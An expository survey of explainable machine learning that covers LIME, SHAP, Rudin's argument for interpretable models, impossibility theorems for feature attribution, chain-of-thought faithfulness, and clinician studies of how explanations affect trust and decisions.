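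Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The model classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

LIME's inventors acknowledged its limits. If the opaque model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input, no linear surrogate will match it. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", removing patches of a photograph will not reveal this, because every patch is sepia. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) added that the fitting procedure itself introduces uncertainty, since LIME learns only from a sample of nearby inputs.

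Shapley values come from game theory, which uses them to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them in a method called SHAP. Imagine revealing a patient's features to the model one at a time. Each one changes the output by some amount, which may depend on the features revealed before it. A feature's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

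φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output from adding i to S.

Most models can't run with features missing, so SHAP computes f(S) as the model's average output over the possible values of the missing features. Developers often simplify this calculation by assuming that features are independent, which can produce impossible patients, such as a pregnant 90-year-old. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so most programs only approximate the sum.

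Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that no other attributions have all three of the following properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a base value. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution does not fall. LIME would produce Shapley values if it used one particular weighting in place of π, but with its usual weighting it violates the first property, the third, or both.

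### One output, two correct attributions

Gradients and Shapley values can disagree when both are correct. For example, the model f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 1 at the input (2, 0.5). Its gradient there is (x₂, x₁) = (0.5, 2), so a small change in the second feature has four times the effect of an equal change in the first.

For the Shapley values, suppose a missing feature counts as 0, so the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 0 until both features are present, then 1. Whichever feature is added second gets all the credit. Each is added second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

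The gradient measures how the output would change if one feature changed a little, while the Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the baseline output among the features. Someone who wanted to raise the output and looked only at the Shapley values would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter which feature they changed.

Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If missing features count as 1 instead of 0, the values become 0.75 and −0.75, and the second feature seems to lower the output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) argues that anyone asking about a feature's contribution has to specify what they are comparing it with. To measure how much an applicant's salary mattered to a loan decision, we have to compare it with another salary, and it is unclear which one to use. In images, a grey baseline makes grey pixels seem to have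 no effect, while a blurred copy of the image makes the model seem to ignore colour.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which first appeared in 2018, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She usually called a model interpretable if its form was restricted to suit its field, as in a short list of rules.

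Her main argument is that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. If a simple surrogate agrees with an opaque model on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users do not know which ones.

Even a surrogate that matches a model's outputs may use different features from the model. COMPAS is a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thought it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

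An explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin showed two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps looked essentially the same, and showed where the evidence was but not how the network used it.

Rudin also compared COMPAS with a short model learned from data. The short model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors at random, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. The short model is not necessarily fair, since it treats young men more harshly than young women, but anybody can see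 and object to this.

The algorithm finds such rules by minimizing the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including. The search is computationally hard, and Rudin admitted that building interpretable models takes more effort and expertise.

She also gave a reason to expect that good ones exist. When data is limited, many different models often fit it with nearly equal accuracy, and she called this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presented this as a conjecture, and it is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for any particular problem.

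Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by running the model again. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that people can compute such statements exactly, whereas a surrogate only approximates the model. Rudin replied that the smallest change to the input may not be the smallest change for the person. That is a good reason to doubt that the statement is useful, but not that it is true. Her argument is much stronger against surrogates, because they have implications for cases that nobody has checked.

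### Whether transparency costs accuracy

If an interpretable model is just as accurate as an opaque one, there is little reason to prefer the opaque one. Rudin called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, particularly for data in tables with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. In a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-score company, the organizers asked for opaque models with explanations. Interpretable models did equally well, and one won a prize.

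Other comparisons partly support her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. Billa and colleagues regard another recent comparison as strong evidence against the trade-off. They also tested interpretable models on 216 data sets and found that no method was reliably the best at classification. Developers who try only one interpretable method may therefore attribute poor results to interpretability when a different interpretable method would have done better.

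However, opaque models for tabular data have improved a great deal since Rudin wrote. On the *TabArena* (2025) benchmark, neural networks and large collections of decision trees took the top 15 places. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's 220-million-parameter network ranks first of 89 entries on the same benchmark and beat the best model of an older type in 96% of comparisons. These rankings show how often one model beats another, but not by how much, so a model that was 0.1 points more accurate on every data set would win 100% of the time.

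The interpretable competitors are also not always easy to interpret. Many of them are additive models, which replace each weight of a linear model with a curve:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. Some versions also include a surface for each important pair of features. Anyone can plot these surfaces, but Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that they are often too irregular for practitioners to understand or check against what they know. Koike's alternative allows only surfaces with one simple shape. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. A model that people can actually read may therefore sacrifice little accuracy, but benchmarks that count every additive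 model as interpretable will not measure that loss.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text, where single pixels and words mean little by themselves. She pointed to networks that classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. These comparisons are part of the calculation, and the networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and people cannot see why it rates two heads as alike.

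There seems to be no general rule for how much accuracy a transparent model loses. The loss is often small for tables with meaningful features, and less certain elsewhere. Even a small loss can matter, since one percentage point of accuracy over 100,000 patients means 1,000 more mistakes. Rudin suggested that organizations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least show how much accuracy each hospital or court would lose by using an interpretable model instead.

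### Transparency without comprehension

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model, because people still need background knowledge to reason about what they see. They cite a study in which people were asked to name the most important feature in a decision tree. Participants tended to choose the feature in the first question, which is not necessarily right. In a medical tree, for example, the first question might send only a few unusual patients down a separate branch, while a later one decides the result for nearly everyone else.

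*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) tested the effect of transparency in experiments with 3,800 people. All participants saw models that gave the same outputs, and only the number of features and the visibility of the model's workings varied. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, so it was more simulatable. But they were no better at following the model when this was to their advantage. People who could see the workings were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

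This is a problem for Rudin's position, but not a decisive one, because developers, auditors and defendants' lawyers can also examine a transparent model, with more time than its users and for other purposes. The experiments do show that a model can be simulatable without leading to good decisions, so developers still have to test whether people make good decisions with it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

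Explanations of opaque models can also fail by persuading people of something false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

Suppose the readmission model flags a patient because she is in ward 7. "She is frail and has been admitted twice before" would be a plausible explanation, but not a faithful one. The faithful explanation, "She is in ward 7", would sound absurd, but it is more useful here because it reveals the model's shortcut. If developers choose explanation methods by asking doctors which explanations they like, they may discard the methods that expose faults.

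*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since explanations can have legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, calling the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue and noting that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model is right. It is dangerous to treat people's approval of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful. But developers still need explanations that are comprehensible as well as faithful, because a faithful explanation that nobody understands is of little use.

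Researchers have separate measures for these qualities, but no agreed standard. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed 15 surveys of the field and grouped their criteria. It classed faithfulness as a property of the explanation and satisfaction as a property of the user. None of the surveys specified an acceptable level of either. A developer could therefore show that one method was more faithful than another, but not that it was faithful enough for use in a hospital.

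### What attributions cannot reveal

Mathematical results also limit how much people can learn from attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

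A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

An attribution can satisfy these properties and still leave out what people want to know. Suppose a loan model has one feature, income. It gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, and the average chance is 50%. Completeness then requires an attribution of +10 points to income, whether the chance keeps rising with income or peaks just below the applicant's income and then falls. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether earning more would help.

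Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with many features. They fix the model's behaviour near the input and change its behaviour further away to give the attribution any value they like. So two models can have the same attribution no matter how differently they behave near the input.

They express the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting the behaviour in the worst case where it is present. Its specificity is its chance of correctly reporting nothing in the worst case where it is absent. The theorem states that

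specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for both, so the test is no better than guessing.

The theorem applies to models flexible enough to take such shapes, which includes most neural networks but not linear models. It also describes the worst case, which training might rarely produce, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tables and three sets of images. For 20 inputs per data set, they used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

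These results show that people often use Shapley values to answer a question they were not designed for, not that the values are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival estimates, a conclusion that does not follow from such values.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. With about 20,000 runs, one could detect whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an output, catching an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The developers who altered the ward number in a few records used the same approach, and they would need far fewer runs because there are so few wards. Other researchers have tested attribution methods on models with known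 faults, which gives more direct evidence of whether the methods help.

A second impossibility result, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. If a patient has two blood-pressure readings taken a minute apart, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A faithful ranking must change if retraining produces the other model. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two readings unranked.

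The proof relies on the same fact that made Rudin hopeful, that many different models can have similar accuracy. This fact also affects transparent models. A linear model might put its weight on either reading, and a doctor who saw a weight of zero on the other could easily conclude that it was medically irrelevant.

### Network internals and written reasoning

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal representations and computations, belongs partly to each side of Lipton's division. Researchers begin after training, as with a post-hoc explanation, but they want to know how the model works. In effect, they are trying to make an opaque network decomposable.

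One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as combinations of a few components from a long list. Researchers hope that each component will stand for something people recognize, so that they can describe an activation as "mentions an infection" plus "patient is elderly". But the rewritten activations only approximate the originals, and people have to decide what each component means. Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore applies here too, until researchers show that changing a component changes the output as their description predicts.

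Developers can also build such a tool into the model itself. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its calculation interpretable. The network was more accurate than other interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested, and slightly less accurate than the best opaque models on some. The autoencoder's components are part of the calculation, so whether they match it is not the same concern as with a post-hoc explanation, but people can still misread what the components mean.

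A language model's written reasoning is another mixed case. If the model answers first and then justifies its answer, the justification is a text explanation in Lipton's sense and may be no more faithful than the second model's comments on the game. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so these steps can affect the answer and are partly a record of the calculation. But producing each word involves an even larger calculation, and the text may not mention everything that influenced the answer. Developers can test whether a step matters by altering it and checking whether the answer changes.

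*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness with activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. If an explanation is faithful, the same parts of the input and the network should matter for both the explanation and the answer. Models that gave more plausible explanations also tended to give more faithful ones, and larger models did better on both measures. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample was small and another language model judged the plausibility. A correlation across models also cannot show whether any single explanation is faithful. Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they rely on a language model's written reasoning to understand its behavior.

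## What experts say they need from a model

Some researchers asked doctors what they wanted from a computer long before 2017, when Lipton complained that few did. In 1980 a group of physicians in and around Stanford University rated the ability to explain advice above 14 other demands. More recent researchers have mostly interviewed small groups of clinicians, who generally want explanations too, but for different purposes. Some of the information they ask for has little to do with how a model reached its output.

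### The 1980 survey

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about consultation systems, which are programs that advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment. The questionnaire listed 15 things such a system should do. The physicians marked how strongly they agreed with each, and Teach and Shortliffe scored the answers from −2 to +2. These are ten of the averages:

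| A consultation system should... | Average |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| show common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
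| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation scored 0.28 points higher than the next demand, a gap that is probably too large to be sampling error. The low scores for accuracy show only that the physicians did not require a system to be infallible. The questionnaire mentioned accuracy only in the two statements containing "never", so a physician who wanted a program to be right 99% of the time could have disagreed with both. Teach and Shortliffe did not ask physicians to choose between accuracy and explanation, so the results don't show whether they would give up one for the other. They nevertheless concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

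The physicians came from two groups. The first was 85 people who had registered for a two-day Stanford tutorial on AI in medicine and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. For the second, Teach and Shortliffe wrote to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors nearby, and 61 (41%) replied after a reminder. Enthusiasts were probably overrepresented in both groups. Of the 146 physicians, 22% had extensive experience with computers, including designing computer systems, which must have been very unusual for doctors in 1980. But demands differed little between subgroups, so the enthusiasts alone do not seem to explain the result. Teach and Shortliffe admitted in a footnote that they could not generalize with certainty to the whole country, but in their recommendations they saw no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

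Half of the tutorial's participants answered the questionnaire again at the end. Their average rating across all the demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, and they still ranked the demands in the same order. Teach and Shortliffe took this as a sign that physicians were serious about the demands. The higher ratings could also reflect the influence of the speakers, 15 researchers who worked on consultation systems.

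### When programs could recite their rules

In 1980 people who worked on these programs had a fairly specific kind of explanation in mind. Shortliffe had developed MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program whose knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its developers had written with the help of specialists. For example, a rule might be that if a bacterium has a certain shape and takes up a certain stain, this is evidence that it belongs to a certain species. The program started from the conclusion it had to reach, searched for rules that could establish it, and asked the physician for any missing facts. The physician could type WHY in response to a question to see the rule that the program was trying to apply, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion.

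MYCIN was therefore decomposable, and its explanations came directly from its structure. Physicians had little reason to worry about whether the explanations were faithful, and the questionnaire did not cover this. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that were "understandable and persuasive". That recommendation was fairly safe for a program that could only print its own rules, but it is much riskier for a language model, which can write a persuasive justification of almost anything.

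MYCIN could explain itself, but it did not come into routine use. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by its developers, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Physicians had to type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and most of them seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. The developers expected physicians to reject the program for such reasons, so they never tried it in a clinic. Yet the surveyed physicians had ranked low effort only ninth of the 15 demands. The team's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors plan chemotherapy. It took five to seven minutes and replaced a paper form that they filled in by hand. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began to use it, on a limited scale, in May 1981.

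Throughout the 1970s, the developers were convinced that explanations were crucial to acceptance, and that doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs largely because they offered none. They acknowledged that they could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic. They ran the survey instead, and cited its result as a reason to continue their research on explanation. The survey showed that physicians shared the developers' belief, which is weaker evidence than a test of the belief would have been.

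### Explanations to act on

Clinicians often want an explanation to help them decide what to do next. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted guidance on how to use an output and act on it more than they wanted technical transparency, and what they needed to know depended on their role and the situation. Mingels and Penders used theories that treat knowledge as a product of its social setting, which may have made them more likely to find that needs vary with context. But researchers with other approaches have also found that clinicians want guidance on what to do.

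*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. They tried a mock-up of a program that predicts viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus. The mock-up showed three invented patients, with LIME explanations of their risk. One participant, who could already judge the risk from a patient's viral load, said, "I need something to intervene on." This participant gave the example of a patient with a 67% chance of failure, with 20% of that due to drug abuse, 15% to missed medication and 15% to homelessness, and would then ask a social worker to look for housing.

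That would be sensible if LIME listed causes, but its weights describe how the model's output responds when parts of the input change, and they need not add up to the patient's risk. Suppose that homeless patients in the training data often lacked insurance too, and that the lack of insurance kept them from getting their medication. The model might still put most of the weight on homelessness, much as the flu model gave vaccination a weight that reflected age. Finding the patient a home would then lower the model's output without lowering the risk. The clinicians did have causal reasons for thinking that housing matters. One pointed out that a homeless patient has no address where medication can be sent. But that reason came from the clinician's experience, and the weight on homelessness would be the same without it.

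Some clinicians notice that explanations listing the features behind a prediction leave out causes. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five psychologists at a Danish online clinic. They tried a model that uses questionnaires to predict which of four treatments an applicant needs, and shows which features count for and against each. One complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important." All five trusted the model in general, but they became more hesitant when it relied on a demographic feature with no obvious causal connection to the treatment.

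### Why cardiologists preferred a bar chart

When clinicians have to choose between kinds of explanation, they often choose feature attributions. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, a model's estimate of the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to get suddenly worse. Each participant saw three explanations of the same output:

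- a coloured bar chart of SHAP values for seven laboratory measurements
- a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the measurements that would have changed the model's prediction
- an anchor, which is a rule in words that states conditions under which the model makes this prediction.

Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the anchor last. They found the chart quick to read, but ten of them criticized the anchor's relevance, for instance because it seemed self-evident.

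Because each method came in a different format, it is unclear whether participants preferred Shapley values or the bar charts that displayed them. Seven participants were unsure about part of the chart, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was, although a short explanation usually helped. Nine also thought the chart was useful for judging the prediction's accuracy, but Shapley values divide an output among the features whether or not the output is correct. A physician might become suspicious if an odd feature had the longest bar, but a model can rely on all the expected features and still be wrong about a patient.

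Six participants thought counterfactuals could help with the choice of therapy, but these explanations can mislead doctors about treatment. One of the seven measurements was NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain. A lower value might well have lowered the predicted risk, but doctors don't treat heart failure by removing NT-proBNP from the blood. A counterfactual can be true of the model, like the bank's statement about $1,000 less debt, and still be useless as medical advice. Haas and colleagues also warned that people should interpret counterfactuals carefully before drawing conclusions about treatment.

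Two smaller studies that Haas and colleagues describe had similar results. Ten clinicians who judged predictions of hospitalization for COVID-19 favoured SHAP over two other methods because it seemed simple. Eleven clinicians from various fields, interviewed in the other study, also found SHAP easy to interpret, while counterfactuals gave them more insight but took more effort. So the preference for SHAP may come largely from how quickly a busy person can take it in.

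Patients may want different explanations than physicians do. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals. "Mechanistic" probably refers here to how a disease produces its symptoms. If so, both groups wanted to understand the illness more than the model's calculation.

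### Agreement as a reason for trust

Several clinicians said they would consult an explanation mainly when they disagreed with the model. One of the HIV clinicians would click on it if the model rated a patient as high-risk and the clinician did not, but saw little need to when the two agreed. This saves time, and an explanation could most easily change a decision when there is a disagreement. But they would not look at the explanation when they and the model made the same mistake, or when the model was right because of a shortcut.

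Clinicians can also trust a model too much because it agrees with them. After going through several patients, one of the Danish psychologists said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," but added that both might be wrong. The psychologists had seen no figures on the model's accuracy, so they had almost no evidence except its agreement with their own judgement. A model whose predictions match a good clinician's judgement is probably better than one whose predictions don't, but checking for agreement can't show whether the model is better than the clinician.

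Some clinicians judge the explanation itself in the same way. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of 14 clinicians in Australian critical care, seven wanted explanations that fitted their own mental model. Only four mentioned plausible explanations that might reinforce or challenge their view. One doctor favoured an explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth". The doctor was judging plausibility, which is a poor guide to faithfulness.

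An explanation can still teach clinicians something they will accept. One invented patient in the Danish study feared bridges and heights but had low total scores on all the questionnaires. The psychologists usually relied on these totals and found the case difficult. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to an answer in which the patient had reported having one. Several psychologists had overlooked this answer, but they could check it immediately in the patient's record, so they didn't have to take the prediction or the explanation on trust.

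### Information about the model as a whole

Clinicians also ask for information that no explanation of a single output would contain. *Clinicians' Voice*, a 2024 paper on explainable AI in healthcare, describes earlier interviews in which pathologists wanted to know what data developers had used to train a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, and how conservative its decisions were. The HIV clinicians asked how the program defined viral failure, and wanted dates on its charts instead of numbered visits. The Danish psychologists wanted evidence that the model was valid, and all five thought it should take account of what applicants wrote in their own words. Developers can meet all these requests without making the model transparent, by documenting the data, publishing test results and, for the last request, building a better model.

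The psychologists relied most on a display of the model's uncertainty. To produce it, the developers ran the network 100 times for each patient, switching off a random 5% of it each time, and plotted the spread of the predicted probabilities. A narrow shape meant that the prediction hardly varied between runs. The psychologists confused the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the plots correctly, and one wanted the team to review any case in which the shapes for different treatments overlapped too much. A physician working with MAI-DxO would need a way to pick out the cases that the system gets wrong, and this display comes closer to that than a list of features does. It works only if the spread is wider in those cases, which developers can check against known answers.

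Professional responsibility is another reason to want explanations. Physicians feel legally as well as ethically responsible for what happens to their patients, so Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten of them about where they expected errors with medical AI. A physician who may have to defend a decision needs reasons to give, even if nobody disputes the model's accuracy. The Dutch clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but said they had little legal or organizational support when an output was uncertain or wrong.

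Engineers, by contrast, want explanations for debugging. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020), based on interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organizations, reports that most explanations then in use served engineers debugging their models rather than the people affected by the outputs. An engineer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation even if it sounds absurd, while a clinician looking for a reason to treat a patient may dismiss the same explanation as nonsense. They could therefore disagree about which explanation method is best and both be right about their own needs.

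### What clinicians say and what they do

Two surveys suggest that experts will use some models that don't explain themselves. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice in late 2024. It also notes that clinicians would find many of the models in clinical use hard to interpret. Haas and colleagues cite another survey, in which only 27.5% of 40 computing and healthcare professionals received explanations from the AI systems in routine use. These figures don't show how many physicians rely on an opaque model for a diagnosis, and some of the uses may have been minor.

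These figures are compatible with a weaker claim, that explanations make experts more willing to use a model, and the interviews give it some support. One HIV clinician said that she would probably trust the program more if she understood how it calculated the risk. But people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour, and it is easy to agree that explanations are important. Kelly and colleagues, for example, planned to ask the Danish psychologists how much they cared about seeing the weight of each questionnaire in the model. Few people would answer that they did not care. Participants might answer differently if they had to spend an extra minute on every patient to read the explanation, or accept a less accurate model to get one.

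The settings were also artificial. The HIV program was not running, and the risk levels on the screen were illustrations. Haas and colleagues trained their model on 173 sets of measurements and described it as unfit for clinical use. No participant in these two studies or the Danish one faced the consequences of following bad advice. Samples of 5, 15 or 16 can reveal the kinds of reasons clinicians have, and misunderstandings that developers would not have anticipated, such as the belief that a SHAP chart shows how accurate a prediction is. They are much too small to show how common these views are.

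Stated preferences may not predict which explanation persuades people. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians accepted a model's advice more readily with an explanation in clinical terms than with SHAP values or with the result alone. The cardiologists who chose SHAP were not offered a clinical explanation of this kind. Accepting more advice does not necessarily help patients. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment in which clinicians performed best when they saw the model's prediction without any explanation.

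## Experiments on how explanations change experts' decisions

Researchers can learn from interviews what experts want from a model, but not whether an explanation helps them decide well. To test that, researchers show people a model's advice with and without an explanation and compare their decisions. These experiments have measured four outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse.

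### Trust, agreement, accuracy and reliance

Reported trust is whether people say on a questionnaire that they trust the model. Agreement is the share of cases in which their final decision matches the model's output, and accuracy is the share in which their decision is correct. Measuring appropriate reliance takes two numbers: the share of good advice people follow and the share of bad advice they reject.

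Both numbers come from cases in which the person and the model disagree at first, because when they agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at these cases and defines over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of correct outputs that they refuse to switch to. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also bases its measures on disagreements, for the same reason.

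Few medical studies measure enough to distinguish effects on clinicians' performance, attitudes and actions. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 33 studies that measured performance, 20 that measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 that measured actions such as agreement. Only five studies, or 11%, measured all three. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports.

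If the model in an experiment is never wrong, participants' accuracy only measures how often they agree with it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so a participant who followed it blindly would have got everything right. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, though not in the title. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a better design, in which each participant judged four correct and four incorrect answers from an AI system and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. Someone who believed every answer would have earned only half of the $2 bonus.

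### A worked example

Suppose an expert working alone is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The expert can get advice from model A, which is right on 80, or model B, which is right on 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 40 |
| Only the model right | 25 | 10 |
| Only the expert right | 15 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 20 |

With only two possible answers, the expert and the model disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 40 cases with either model. Suppose that without explanations the expert sides with the model in 40% of disagreements, whoever is right. With model A, the expert then gets 74 cases right: the 55 cases that both had right, 10 of the 25 that only the model had right, and 9 of the 15 that only the expert had right.

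Now suppose that explanations make the model more convincing, so the expert sides with it in 80% of disagreements, again regardless of which is right. Accuracy with model A rises to 55 + 20 + 3 = 78, but accuracy with model B falls from 40 + 4 + 18 = 62 to 40 + 8 + 6 = 54.

In general, if the rate of siding with the model rises by d in all disagreements, accuracy changes by

d × (M − E)

where M is the number of cases only the model had right and E is the number only the expert had right. M − E is also the difference between the model's accuracy and the expert's, which is +10 for model A and −20 for model B. So explanations that simply make people more compliant will help if the model is better than the expert and do harm if it is worse. They also can't make the pair more accurate than the better of the two. Even an expert who always sided with model A would be right on only 80 cases.

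To do better than that, the expert has to tell good advice from bad. If the expert follows model A in 80% of the disagreements where it is right, but in only 40% of those where it is wrong, accuracy is 55 + 20 + 9 = 84. The expert's final answer then matches the model's in 86 cases, compared with 92 when the expert follows it in 80% of all disagreements. A study that measured only agreement would therefore rate the worse explanation higher.

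Average accuracy can also rise even when accuracy falls on the cases the model gets wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. It rose by three points on cases where the advice was correct and fell by seven where it was incorrect.

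### A review of 51 imaging studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. They counted how many of the studies with explicit measurements found a benefit:

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
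| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
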